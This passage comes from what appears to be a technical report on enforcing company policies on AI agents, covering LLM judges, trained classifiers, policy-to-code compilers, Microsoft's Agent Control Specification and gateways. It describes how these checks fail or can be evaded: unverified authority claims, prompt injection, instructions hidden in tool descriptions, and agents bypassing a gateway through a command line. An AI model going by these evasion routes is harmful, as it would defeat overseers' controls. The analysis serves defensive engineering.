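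A judge can also apply the stricter standard if instructed to. Kang's judge was instructed to trust only values confirmed by tool results and to disregard users' claims. The researchers tested this on the 24 refusal tasks by having the simulated customer insist that a supervisor had already approved the request. GPT 5.4 got 21 of the tasks right in every attempt with the judge and 18 without it. The instruction probably helped, but three tasks that the judge had handled perfectly went wrong at least once when the customer made this claim.

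The agent's own statements can mislead a judge as well. In one run, the judge accepted the agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference. A coded check in the airline's software then rejected the payment because the card's balance was too low.

A separate judge still seems better than asking the agent to check itself. When GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it completed 50% of tasks in all four attempts, against 58% with a second copy of GPT 5.4 as the judge. A different model might be better still. According to Google's guidance, as summarised in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), judges that grade AI output may score related models more highly, favour longer answers and miss unsafe ones. These biases may not carry over in full, because approving a tool call is different from grading an answer.

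### Training a classifier for one rule

The judges described so far can read any policy at run time. The alternative is to train a classifier for one fixed policy. According to Mazza and Levi (2026) in *BARRED*, a trained classifier is usually faster and more accurate than a model that reads policies, but it needs retraining when the policy changes, while the model adapts immediately.

Their system tries to make training cheap by having a language model invent difficult cases for a rule and label each one as a violation or not. An "advocate" model then defends the label to two judge models, and the system keeps the case only if both judges accept the label. The system trains the classifier on a thousand of these cases. The table gives accuracy on test cases that people selected and labelled.

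| What the model checks | GPT-4.1-nano, prompted | GPT-4.1-nano, trained | Best larger model, prompted | OpenAI's 20B policy-reading safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a user who repeats a message | 52% | 96% | 94% | 89% |
| No disclosure of employees' GPS locations | 70% | 87% | 87% | 77% |
| Whether a research plan follows instructions | 52% | 93% | 92% | 87% |
| Whether a text gives health advice | 80% | 89% | 85% | 75% |

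Training greatly improved the small model, but its lead over the best prompted model on the first three rules, GPT-5-mini, was about three test cases at most. GPT-5-mini had also produced the training cases, so training may mostly have copied its judgement into a smaller model. That would still be worthwhile for a company that wants cheaper checks.

*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) tested trained classifiers on real queries at JPMorgan. A one-billion-parameter model, tiny by current standards, learned to detect prompt injection in queries to a search tool for financial reports. It classified 95% of 581 queries correctly, compared with 78% for a prompted GPT-5.2. Another model had written GPT-5.2's prompt, and a person might have closed some of the gap by testing and revising it.

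A second classifier, which detects off-topic questions to a chatbot, scored 76%, compared with 72% for GPT-5.2. Neither figure means much, because 154 of the 200 test queries were harmless and a filter that approved everything would have scored 77%.

Neither study reports how long its checks took. Both say small trained models should be faster and cheaper to run, which seems likely given their size. Changing the rule is easier with a policy-reading judge, since someone only has to edit a sentence, while a trained classifier needs new cases and another round of training. Both need testing again after a change, though, which reduces the work the judge saves.

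For the retailer, a trained classifier would suit identity numbers, because their definition rarely changes and the agent sends many messages. A judge that reads the policy would be better for a returns policy that changes every season.

### A classifier inside a coded rule

Code and a model can also share a decision. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced in June that rules at AgentCore's gateway could use the results of classifiers for prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive information. The classifier returns a score, and the rule determines what happens next. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* explains that developers previously had to write the threshold comparison themselves. Now they state the threshold in the Cedar rule, and the gateway calls the classifier and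 applies the decision.

The retailer's pattern for identity numbers missed any number that the model spelled out in words. It could keep the pattern and add a rule for email, shown here in pseudo-code:

```
# No identity number to outsiders, even in words
forbid send_email
unless every address in call.to is in staff_directory
       or ( id_score(call.body) is present
            and id_score(call.body) < 0.8 )
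```

The classifier reads only the body of the email, and code checks everything else. This rule doesn't affect a message to a colleague, whatever its score. A message to customer 4471 passes if it scores 0.35 and fails if it scores 0.92. Without the words "is present", a similar rule in Cedar might produce an error whenever the classifier was offline. The engine would then ignore the rule and let every email through.

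The retailer would have to choose the threshold by scoring old emails and looking at the mistakes, because a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean an 80% chance that the email contains an identity number. A lower threshold catches more identity numbers but also blocks more harmless messages.

### A 1% error rate over 10,000 calls

Suppose the retailer's agent proposes 10,000 emails, and a classifier that checks them all wrongly approves 1% of the emails that break the policy and wrongly blocks 1% of those that don't. The results depend heavily on how many emails break the policy.

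| Emails that break the policy | Caught | Missed | Wrongly blocked | Share of refusals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 91% |
| 100 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 10 | 90 | 8% |

If violations are rare, most refusals are mistakes, and staff who review them may stop taking them seriously. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this. With 100 violations among 10,000 emails, a classifier that approved everything would have a 1% error rate but miss all 100 violations.

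The chance of at least one error also grows with the number of calls. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls and its errors are independent, a task that needs ten checked calls has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of having at least one wrongly blocked. Under the same assumption, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. In practice the errors probably aren't independent, and an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it.

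Few of the classifiers above came close to a 1% error rate. The best score on the rule about GPS locations was 87% accuracy, which would mean 1,300 errors in 10,000 of the retailer's emails, although everyday emails are probably easier to classify than the test cases.

Letting code decide first reduces the number of emails wrongly blocked. If 9,000 of the emails go to staff and the rule exempts them, the classifier decides only the other 1,000. If all 100 violations are among those, the classifier still misses one, but it wrongly blocks 9 emails instead of 99. The retailer can perhaps accept one missed violation in 10,000 emails. A bank that relied on a model to approve large transfers probably couldn't accept even one missed violation, so it would also need a coded limit or a person's approval.

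## Can a language model translate a policy into rules safely?

A judge model rereads the policy for every call. A language model can instead translate the policy into rules once, and a policy engine then applies them without any model. A mistake in the translation affects every call the rule covers, but people can look for it before the agent goes live. Models can already do most of the drafting. Automatic checks are good at finding rules that can never work, but they can't find a working rule that misstates the policy, so someone who knows the policy still has to review the rules.

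### Amazon's four steps

Amazon's service is a fairly typical example. In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced that it could turn plain English into Cedar, and it now writes Dogwood rules too. Amazon describes four steps:

1. Split the document into single rules.
2. Set aside the rules that the language can't express.
3. Translate the rest, using the tools' schema so that the names match.
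4. Validate each rule with Dogwood's own command-line tools. If a rule fails, return the error messages to the model and let it try again, up to a fixed number of times.

The second step comes before translation because a model might otherwise translate "no wire transfers on bank holidays" into a rule that passes validation but enforces something else.

Splitting a policy sentence into separate rules can allow actions that the policy forbids. The imaginary bank allows refunds only between 9:00 and 17:00 UTC, and only up to $2,500. Amazon's service correctly writes one permit with two conditions. If it had written a separate permit for each condition, a refund would have needed to satisfy only one of them, and the agent could have paid out $10,000 at noon. Both permits would have passed validation. AWS's seven rules for a trading agent had this fault, as described earlier.

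A limit of 2,500 would also pass validation if the refund tool counted in cents, which would make the actual limit $25. Amazon reminds authors that the document and the tool must use the same units.

The service also fills gaps in the policy with reasonable choices that nobody at the bank made. The bank wants to reject any dispute description that contains a Social Security number but doesn't specify how confident the classifier must be, so the service uses a default threshold of 0.2. The policy also doesn't specify whether failed transfers count towards the $50,000 cap, and the service counts them.

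Policy authors can avoid this by writing more precisely. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against conditions such as "when the amount is reasonable", and against "A or B and C" without brackets. The policy's owner still has to do much of the hard work, because they must settle the same questions in English instead of code.

Amazon returns each rule beside the sentence it came from, so the owner can compare them. Amazon doesn't report how often its translations are right.

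### Rules from a closed vocabulary

*NOMOS* does report error counts, for a compiler built at the company Corners. The company hasn't released the compiler, but it has published every rule that the compiler produced for its tests. One of them, for the airline benchmark discussed earlier, looks like this:

```
id         AIR-AUTO-FBD-03
type       FORBIDDEN
tools      update_reservation_flights
predicate  cabin_is_basic_economy
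clause     "Basic economy flights cannot be modified."
```

The predicate is a named condition that is true or false for a given call. A FORBIDDEN rule blocks the listed tools while the predicate is true, and the other type, PRECONDITION, blocks them until it becomes true. The last line keeps the original sentence so an auditor can see where the rule came from.

The model must choose predicates from a fixed list of 34, which people prepared for three customer-service domains. Each predicate comes with code that decides whether it is true, a list of the tools that can change the answer, and a list of the arguments it reads. In an earlier version, the model had more freedom, and some of its rules blocked exactly what the policy allowed. Now the model can only complete the phrase "block when", and ordinary code works out the type of rule.

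The compiler makes four passes over a policy. In the first, code splits the document into clauses. In the second, a language model proposes rules for each clause five times, because its answers vary. In the third, code checks every proposal, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps the rules that most of the five runs agreed on. The fourth pass writes out the remaining rules, with a report of every repair and rejection.

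While the agent is running, the predicates rely only on tool results and the user's messages. The agent's statements don't count, so it can't satisfy the confirmation rule by claiming the customer agreed.

### How "authenticate the user" blocked authentication

The benchmark's retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation by finding their user number from an email address or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included `find_user_id_by_email` and `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, which were the agent's only ways to authenticate anyone, so no conversation could have got past authentication.

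A reviewer could easily miss this because the rule's wording is almost identical to the policy's. A human employee would understand that "first" doesn't apply to the authentication itself, but a policy engine applies the rule as written.

The compiler can find the fault without understanding the sentence. If T is the set of tools that a rule blocks, and E is the set of tools that can satisfy its predicate, the repair is:

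T′ = T ∖ E

The compiler removes from the rule any tool that the agent needs to satisfy it. Here it removed the two lookup tools and left ten others, including those that cancel orders and change addresses. If no tools remain, the compiler rejects the rule.

The other structural checks are just as simple. They compare the proposed rule with the tool schema and the two lists that come with each predicate.

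| Fault | Example | Airline | Retail | What the compiler does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | The authentication rule | 0 | 4 | Removes that tool from the rule |
| The rule demands confirmation for reading data | The customer must approve a check of a flight's status | 5 | 0 | Limits the rule to tools that change data |
| The predicate reads an argument the tool lacks | A rule on insurance attached to the tool for changing flights | 8 | 1 | Removes that tool from the rule |
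| No tool can ever satisfy the rule | An authentication rule for the airline, which has no authentication tool | 5 | 0 | Rejects the rule |
| The rule covers all tools without good reason | A rule on compensation that also blocks bookings | 11 | 2 | Rejects the rule |

Gemma 4 26B, a model small enough for a company to run on its own hardware, proposed these rules. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes. It wrote an authentication rule that covered all 14 of the airline's tools and would have refused every call.

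### From 79 candidates to 10 rules

The compiler reduced 79 proposed rules to 10 for the airline and 53 to 5 for retail. Most of the rules it removed were duplicates, which naturally occur when a model runs five times over the same policy, so the drop overstates the model's errors. For the airline, 42 rules were duplicates and the compiler rejected another 27. For retail, 45 were duplicates and it rejected three.

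The share of proposals with a structural fault is more informative about the model. It was 37% for the airline (29 of 79) and 13% for retail (7 of 53). In a test with fresh proposals and no checks, the compiler produced 14 airline rules, eight of which could never work properly, and five retail rules, three of which had the same problem. With the checks on, every rule could at least function.

### Fewer violations and fewer changes

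The researchers then ran a customer-service agent with and without the compiled rules, giving it the full policy in its prompt both times. They counted violations using a separate set of handwritten rules, which avoids the circularity in Hong and colleagues' result of zero. The table covers calls that change data, such as bookings and cancellations. The compliant changes are the total minus the violations.

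| Domain | Compiled rules | Changes made | Violations | Compliant changes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Off | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 119 | 39.2% |
| Airline | On | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 113 | 47.6% |
| Retail | Off | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 423 | 52.4% |
| Retail | On | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 542 | 50.2% |

Violations fell sharply, but the airline agent also made only a third as many changes. Nearly all the missing changes were violations. Compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113, so the rules don't seem to have lowered the violation rate mainly by blocking changes indiscriminately.

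The rise in completed airline tasks is weaker evidence. The agent with compiled rules completed 47.6% of the tasks, but an agent that never changed the airline's database might complete up to 48%. This is because the benchmark mainly checks the database's final state, and Kang and colleagues count 24 of the 50 tasks as ones the agent should refuse.

A second agent, running Llama 3.3 70B, shows the problem more clearly. With the same rules, its changes fell from 413 to 28 over 250 runs, while its task success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. At least 89 of the 117 successful runs with the rules must therefore have changed nothing. Compliant changes also fell, from 54 to 26, so the rules probably prevented some of this agent's legitimate work along with its violations.

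Retail is a better test, because the agent made nearly as many changes with the rules as without them. Compliant changes rose from 423 to 542, presumably because the agent often responded to a refusal by asking the customer to confirm. Task success fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even so, the size of the improvement depends on how one reads the policy's confirmation requirement. The agent must get a "yes" before each update, and under the compiled rule each "yes" covers only one attempt. In one airline run, a customer confirmed a booking, the call failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again. The rule blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. If one "yes" can cover all the changes the agent has just described, the retail violations fall from 13.6% to 5.3% instead of from 30.8% to 6.9%. On the airline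 tasks, they fall from 36.8% to 2.6%.

Of the 40 remaining violations in retail, 21 broke two clauses that the compiler had never turned into rules, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. The compiler took rules from only eight of the policy's 12 sections. A missing rule is harder to catch than a faulty one because it leaves the checks nothing to examine.

### Fixing the target before writing the rules

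A different design makes the model state what the policy means before it writes any rules. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for Cedar. The system is meant for access control in general, not just for agents.

In their example, a musician shares a new album through an app. Band members may download tracks, and "the producer may also download any track". Fans may stream a track once it is released. Nobody may download a track under embargo, and the app denies everything else.

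The system first builds a schema, the list of things that rules can refer to. If the schema only gives each user a role such as "band member", a member of one band can download another band's album. In the researchers' run, the model avoided this by linking each album to its own band. Had it used roles, no later check could have found the mistake, because every later check uses the schema.

Next, the model records how the sentences fit together. The sentence about the producer could add a second way to get a download, or it could narrow the first way, so that being in the band is no longer enough. The word "also" suggests it adds a second way. The embargo applies to everyone. The model then writes a short condition for each sentence, and a reviewer approves or rejects each one. If the document doesn't say whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks the reviewer.

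From the approved pieces, ordinary code calculates a floor and a ceiling for each kind of request. The floor is the set of requests that the final policy must allow, and the ceiling is the set that it may allow at most:

floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

The floor and ceiling are equal for downloads because the document says that the app denies everything the document doesn't mention. Where a document leaves cases open, the ceiling is wider than the floor, and the policy can allow or deny those cases.

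The model writes the policy only after that. Cedar's solver compares the policy with the floor and the ceiling for every possible request, and the model can't change either one to make its policy pass. If the policy fails, the system gives the model an example and tells it to "tighten" or "loosen" the policy. When the researchers deliberately removed the embargo rule, the solver found that the producer could download a track under embargo, and the system told the model to tighten the policy.

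Vatsa and colleagues tested the system on 200 requirements, each with a correct reference policy. The system's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 cases (89.0%). When the same model wrote the policy directly, the policy matched the reference in 132 cases (66.0%). Both methods received the correct schema.

Of the 22 failed runs, three never finished. In the other 19, the policy met its target, but the target was wrong. In 17 of those, the target required the policy to allow something that the reference policy denies. For a privacy policy, wrongly allowing something is usually more dangerous than wrongly denying it.

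In a separate test, the system received a finished target for each of 221 tasks and produced a policy that met the target every time. So once someone has settled exactly what a policy should allow, writing the code seems close to a solved problem.

A real company might get a lower figure than 89%, because a language model wrote the 200 requirements from structured specifications, which made them more explicit than most policy documents. The figure might also be higher in practice, because a person who knew the policy might have caught some of the wrong targets. The system has not yet been evaluated with human reviewers.

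The evaluation included three existing requirements documents, on course registration, conference reviewing and health records, for which each method had to write its own schema. Of 316 access requests drawn from the documents, the system decided 268 correctly and direct generation decided 109. Most of the system's failures were requests that its schema couldn't express, whereas direct generation more often gave the wrong answer.

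### A medical policy that blocked almost every write

Hong and colleagues hand-coded only 23 of the 88 requirements in their study's medical records policy. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate the same policy into Cedar. One model wrote the rules, Cedar's tools checked them for errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether the rules matched the policy text. The researchers then replayed recorded runs of medical agents through the finished rules.

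| Recorded runs | Runs that tried to write to a record | Runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 259 | 253 (98%) |
| Hostile tasks | 99 | 99 (100%) |

These figures combine three versions of the agent's tools, including one that already had Hong's guardrails. Mondl and colleagues interpret the high rates as a sign that the new rules catch violations of the many requirements that Hong and colleagues hadn't coded.

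The rules may instead block writes in general. A single rule that forbade every write would have scored 358 out of 358. The rules also blocked ordinary tasks about as often as hostile ones, so the block rate is no evidence that they separate harmful writes from legitimate ones.

The counts for individual rules help decide between these explanations. The two rules that fired most often did so 416 times each. Both block a write unless the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has confirmed. They check the same flag, so they are effectively one rule. The policy requires confirmation, so blocking writes without it is correct, and to that extent the result does show coverage. But this one requirement could account for most of the blocked runs, which would leave little evidence about the other requirements.

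The recordings also can't show what a live agent would have done after a refusal. It could have asked the user to confirm, and then written to the record. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy the rules enforce, but not whether an agent could still do its work under them. Hong's server had a tool for asking the user to reply "CONFIRM", so some blocked runs may have contained a valid confirmation. The published counts don't separate any such runs from the rest.

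At least one rule blocks more than the policy requires. If an entry looks like a duplicate, the policy requires confirming whether the user wants a new one. The Cedar rule, which fired 89 times, forbids duplicates outright because nothing in the recordings let it check for that confirmation. According to comments in the code, the researchers replaced an earlier rule that also blocked urgent orders when the user had asked for urgency.

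Another rule may block too little. The agent may prescribe a drug only after the user confirms having reviewed the patient's allergies. The Cedar rule checks only whether a flag is on. Separate code turns the flag on when the user's messages match a pattern built from words such as "allergy", "checked" and "none". Cedar's tools can confirm that the rule uses the flag correctly, but they can't examine the code that sets it.

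Some of the coverage comes from additional rules that the researchers had a model copy from Hong's server code, not translate from the policy. They say nobody could derive these rules from the policy text alone.

The experiment shows that the translated policy contains a strict confirmation rule that the recorded agents rarely satisfied. A hospital would need to test the rules live before relying on them. Mondl and colleagues make a similar point from their own field testing, in which developers switched the protection off when policies were too narrow.

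### Tests based on the same reading

Running the rules on examples is one way to check them, but someone has to decide the right answer for each example. Two systems leave that decision largely to a language model.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool built at Apple that turns English into Rego. A model extracts the parts of each sentence, such as who may act, on what and for what purpose. The tool can check these parts against a company's list of valid terms. It then writes the Rego and runs tests generated from the same parts. The tests include requests that the rule should allow and requests that it should refuse.

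Of 485 access control statements, the tool accepted 389 as clear enough to translate, and 371 of the resulting rules compiled. Of the compiled rules, 367 (98.9%) passed their negative test and 305 (82.2%) passed their positive test.

The first of these figures is less impressive than it looks because the generated rules deny by default, so a rule that never allowed anything would pass every negative test. The positive tests are more informative. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures there to bad tests rather than bad rules. They may be right, but we can't tell from their results because they didn't compare the rules with reference policies.

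Because the rule and its tests come from the same extraction, the tests can miss extraction errors. Suppose the policy says "Nurses may read prescriptions" and the model extracts "doctors" instead of "nurses". The rule would allow doctors, the positive test would check that a doctor gets access, and all the tests would pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to separate the two steps, perhaps by having a different model or a person write the tests.

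ToolGuard, mentioned earlier as a baseline for Kang and colleagues' judge, takes this approach for agents. According to *NOMOS*, it writes Python code for each tool and revises it until it passes a set of tests. Those tests come from examples of compliance and violation that a language model made up. The ToolGuard researchers also scored the results against 61 human-written tests.

Python can express almost any condition, so ToolGuard isn't limited to a fixed vocabulary as the Corners compiler is. But a program is harder to check than a rule with five parts. The Corners compiler needs only set comparisons to check a rule, while ToolGuard's checks depend on the quality of its examples. Kang and colleagues found that ToolGuard's code can't read the conversation, a weakness that tests of isolated calls might well miss.

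### What a valid rule can still get wrong

Amazon says that validation can show that a rule is well formed and uses names that exist in the schema, but not that it matches what its author meant. Checks like those in *NOMOS* also show that the rule can function. But they check each rule separately, so two rules can both pass and still stop the agent if each blocks a tool that the agent needs to satisfy the other.

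A rule can also run without errors and do the opposite of what the policy requires. During development, the Corners compiler read a telecom policy that said to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". It produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every structural check. The developers' software flagged it only when they replayed recorded calls and saw that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

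A less obvious fault is that the airline's rule on basic economy blocks upgrades, which the policy allows. The airline uses one tool to change flights and cabins, and the rule blocks both changes. An earlier section asked whether a customer could upgrade from basic economy and then change the flight, but under this rule the question never comes up. The researchers found at least four cases where the rule wrongly refused an upgrade. Their hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules couldn't reveal it.

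Better models will probably make fewer mistakes like the telecom rule, but they can help less when the policy itself is unclear. One example is the retailer's sentence "Refunds over €200 need a manager's approval". Automatic checks can confirm that the refund tool has an amount and that the rule doesn't block the tool for requesting approval. They can't determine whether two refunds of €150 on the same order need approval, because the sentence doesn't cover that case. The policy's owner could probably answer in seconds if asked.

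It therefore helps to show reviewers the decisions the rules produce as well as the code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that Greenlight shows a team which recorded calls a proposed change would block before the team accepts it. A list like that would have exposed both the telecom rule and the refused upgrades. It wouldn't have exposed the two retail clauses that never became rules, since a missing prohibition doesn't block anything. To find those, the reviewer has to check the policy for sentences with no corresponding rule.

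## How is one rule made to work across many agents?

A reviewer's approval of the airline's basic economy rule covers only one set of tools, because the rule names `update_reservation_flights`. If the airline builds a second agent with a tool named `modify_booking`, the rule won't stop anything there, even though the policy is the same. Companies can reuse most of a guardrail fairly easily, but they have to redo the binding, which links a rule to the tools and data fields it governs.

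### Five parts of a guardrail

Suppose the retailer adds a second agent, which writes to suppliers for the purchasing team. Its email tool is `outlook_send(recipients, cc, message)`, and its developers built it with a different framework (a software kit for building agents). The retailer's existing rule bans an agent from sending email outside the company after it reads confidential data, and the retailer wants that rule to cover both agents.

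| Part | In the support agent | In the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written control | "Do not send confidential data outside the company" | The same sentence |
| Predicate | "The recipient is inside the company", with code that looks up the staff directory | The same code, if it receives addresses in the same form |
| Rule | Forbid outside email after a confidential read, except to the customer | The same rule, perhaps with a different exception |
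| Binding | The tool is `send_email` and the addresses are in `to` | The tool is `outlook_send` and the addresses are in `recipients` and `cc` |
| Hook | Code that intercepts each call in the first framework | New code for the second framework, unless both agents use a shared gateway |

A mistake in the binding can easily go unnoticed. A rule that forbids calls when `to` contains an outside address lets the purchasing agent's email through, because that agent's call has no `to`. If the binding includes `recipients` but omits `cc`, the rule misses only outside addresses in `cc`.

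Tools with similar schemas can also have different side effects, which the list of arguments doesn't show. A calendar tool may email the meeting notes to every guest, so it can send data outside the company even if its name doesn't include "email". An address like `partners@` may belong to the company but forward everything to fifty outsiders.

Even a single vendor can name agents inconsistently. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says that in the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, an agent's identifier starts with `did:mesh:` in Python and .NET but with `did:agentmesh:` in TypeScript, Rust and Go. A rule written for one prefix doesn't match agents with the other.

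### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

In June 2026 Microsoft announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), which standardises the hook where a check attaches to an agent and the information that a rule receives. Without a common standard, a company with three frameworks has to write the same rule three times, because each framework has its own place to attach checks. A policy engine avoids the rewriting, but it has no model of how an agent works, so somebody still has to decide when to consult it and what to send.

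ACS defines eight interception points at which the host, the program that runs the agent, can ask for a decision. The retailer might use them like this:

| Point | When the host asks | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the session starts | Refuse to start an agent with an unapproved tool |
| `input` | When a user's message arrives | Flag a customer who claims to be a manager |
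| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its context | Remove card numbers |
| `post_model_call` | After the model replies, before the host acts on it | Stop a reply that proposes twenty refunds |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs | Refuse an email to an outside address |
| `post_tool_call` | Before a tool's result goes back to the model | Withhold the fraud notes |
| `output` | Before the user receives the answer | Check a promised delivery date |
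| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session closes | Log a summary for auditors |

At each interception point, the host submits a snapshot of the agent's situation. ACS turns it into a standard input with five parts: the interception point, the item being judged (such as the arguments of a call), the full snapshot, details of the tool, and any evidence other software has added.

The evidence comes from "annotators", which can be classifiers, language models or outside services. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths*, from August 2026, describes an example with a demonstration bank agent. Some test customers pressed the agent with unverified claims of authority, and no data field distinguished their requests from legitimate ones. Microsoft added a classifier and compared it with a stricter prompt on 120 generated cases. Both stopped the agent from giving in, but the agent mishandled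 47% of the legitimate cases with the stricter prompt and 27% with the classifier, the same as before the classifier was added.

The policy, written in Rego or Cedar, then returns a verdict. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* (ACS) lists five possible verdicts. The host may proceed (allow), proceed and record a warning (warn), or block the action (deny). It may have to ask a person (escalate), and must block the action if no approval system is available. It may also have to use an altered version of the item (transform), for example with a Social Security number removed. Amazon's engine can't alter items this way. If ACS fails, the verdict is deny.

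### The email agent in two programming languages

Microsoft's example is an email agent that must not write to outsiders. The main settings, slightly shortened, are in a file known as a manifest:

```
intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy_target: "$.tool_call.args"
    tool_name_from: "$.tool_call.name"
    policy: { id: email_policy }
tools:
  send_email: { clearance: internal }
```

The manifest configures ACS to check every call before it runs. It also specifies where in the snapshot to find the call's name and arguments, and which policy to apply. The policy is a separate Rego file that blocks emails to outside recipients. A Python program and a Node (JavaScript) program each load this manifest and submit the same proposed email, addressed to an outside recipient, for checking. Both get the verdict "deny".

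The two programs should agree, because both load the same compiled engine and evaluate the same Rego file. This is useful because a team can move its agent from Python to Node without rewriting the rule. But the example keeps the binding fixed, since both programs propose a call to `send_email` with an argument `to`, while the retailer's purchasing agent has `recipients` and `cc`.

The manifest's `policy_target` could point to the addresses, `args.to` in one agent and `args.recipients` in the other, so that the rule stayed the same. However, a manifest has only one `policy_target` for each interception point, not one for each tool, so an agent with several tools would probably need extra code to put its calls into a common form first.

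Facts about the session need a common form too. ACS stores nothing between calls, so the host must supply earlier calls, approvals and the labels of any data the agent has read. If one team's host records approvals as `approved` and another's as `approval_status`, a shared rule that checks approvals will work for only one of them. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the engine's documentation, a verdict can also include labels for the host to attach to new data. The retailer could use such a label to mark a case written after the agent had read the fraud notes, but the host would have to save the label and supply it on later calls.

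ACS is still in beta. Microsoft's *AgentControlSpecification 0.3.1-beta.0*, the listing for its .NET package, shows one newer beta, dated 27 July 2026, with 219 downloads. That count excludes packages for other programming languages, so it is a poor measure of total use. Microsoft has made ACS the policy layer of version 5.0 of its toolkit and warns that details may change. IBM and KPMG tried it in a private preview and praised it, but their published statements contain no results.

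### When a shared rule meets a local exception

Manifests can inherit from one another, so a security team can write a parent manifest for the whole company and each agent's team can add to it. The two levels will sometimes conflict, such as when the company bans outside email but the support agent's team permits email to customers.

Microsoft offers four ways to resolve conflicts between rules in version 4.0.0 of the toolkit's .NET package. If any deny overrides every allow, the support agent can't answer its customers. If the most specific rule applies, it can, but then any team can undo a company-wide ban with one local permit. The other two options are to let any allow override every deny, or to apply the rule with the highest priority.

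In Cedar, a forbid always overrides a permit, and that seems the better default for a privacy rule. The exception for customers then has to go into the shared rule, where the security team will see it.

### A hook in each agent or one gateway for all

A company can avoid installing hooks by sending all tool traffic through a gateway, as AWS does. This has become easier because many tools now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* explains that the protocol has no built-in check on whether a call should go ahead. Microsoft's toolkit can sit between the agent and the tool servers and add this check.

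A gateway applies the rule whichever framework an agent uses, and a team can't forget to install the check. It can also inspect tool descriptions before the model reads them. An attacker who runs a tool server can hide instructions in a description, or give a tool a name that closely resembles a trusted tool's, and Microsoft's toolkit scans for both.

But a gateway handles only the traffic that reaches it. It doesn't receive the agent's answer to the user, and it receives the conversation only if the agent forwards that too. It also misses functions that run inside the agent's program, such as one that reads a local file. The PocketOS agent would have bypassed a gateway by contacting Railway from a command line.

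A hook on the command line would have received that request, but it would have needed a rule that could recognise a deletion in the text of a command. Hooks also have access to the conversation and the final answer, but every team has to install and configure them. By default, Microsoft's toolkit denies a call when a policy check fails but allows every call when nobody has loaded any policies. A developer could add the toolkit, forget the policy files, and still have a dashboard that shows the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that denies by default.

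*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. Developers connect each agent to a client by changing about ten lines of the agent's code. The client forwards every tool call to a central server and applies the server's decision. The rules are therefore in one place and can refer to the agent's identity, the type of tool, the arguments and the session's history. However, the server relies on each team to report its agent's identity, role and trust level correctly. Luo and colleagues publish the software but no measurements of how well it works.

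For a company with many agents, the gateway seems the better place for rules that must always hold, as long as the network blocks other routes to the same systems. Chris McHenry of Aviatrix, which tested ACS and sells network firewalls, similarly argues for enforcing rules in the network because it is the one layer the agent doesn't control. Hooks are worth the extra work for agents that have local tools or whose rules depend on the conversation.

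### Labels instead of tool names

Neither a gateway nor a hook can tell that `send_email`, `outlook_send` and a calendar tool all send data to people. A company can record this once for each tool and write the rule about the label. In pseudo-code, the retailer's records and rule might be:

```
send_email      SENDS_MESSAGE   recipients = to
outlook_send    SENDS_MESSAGE   recipients = recipients + cc
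create_meeting  SENDS_MESSAGE   recipients = guests

forbid any tool labelled SENDS_MESSAGE
when   session.labels_read includes CONFIDENTIAL
       and some address in recipients
           is not in staff_directory
           and is not session.customer_email
```

Labels save more work as the number of rules grows. If a company binds each of r rules to each of t tools, it may need up to r × t bindings. With labels, it needs about r + t entries. For 20 rules and 30 tools, that is about 50 entries instead of up to 600 bindings. A new tool needs one reviewed entry that assigns its label, and every rule for that label then applies to it. However, a wrong label affects every rule that uses it.

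Without a shared label, a check can miss services added later, as happened at Microsoft's demonstration bank. Its agent had a well-tested check that required authorisation before anyone could read or change a sensitive customer's deposit account. The bank later added loans, brokerage and client records, but none of those services called the check. On 72 test prompts, the agent broke the requirement 8% of the time. A stricter prompt reduced this to 6%. A single rule based on a shared label, the `risk_tier` field that every service returned, reduced it to zero.

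If a result contains no `risk_tier`, the published rule treats the customer as "standard" and lets the data through. The part on reading data also applies only to tools on a list of read tools. A service could therefore return sensitive data unchecked, much as the loan service did before, if it omitted the field or if nobody had added its read tool to the list. Treating a missing tier as sensitive would be safer.

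### Who decides what a tool does?

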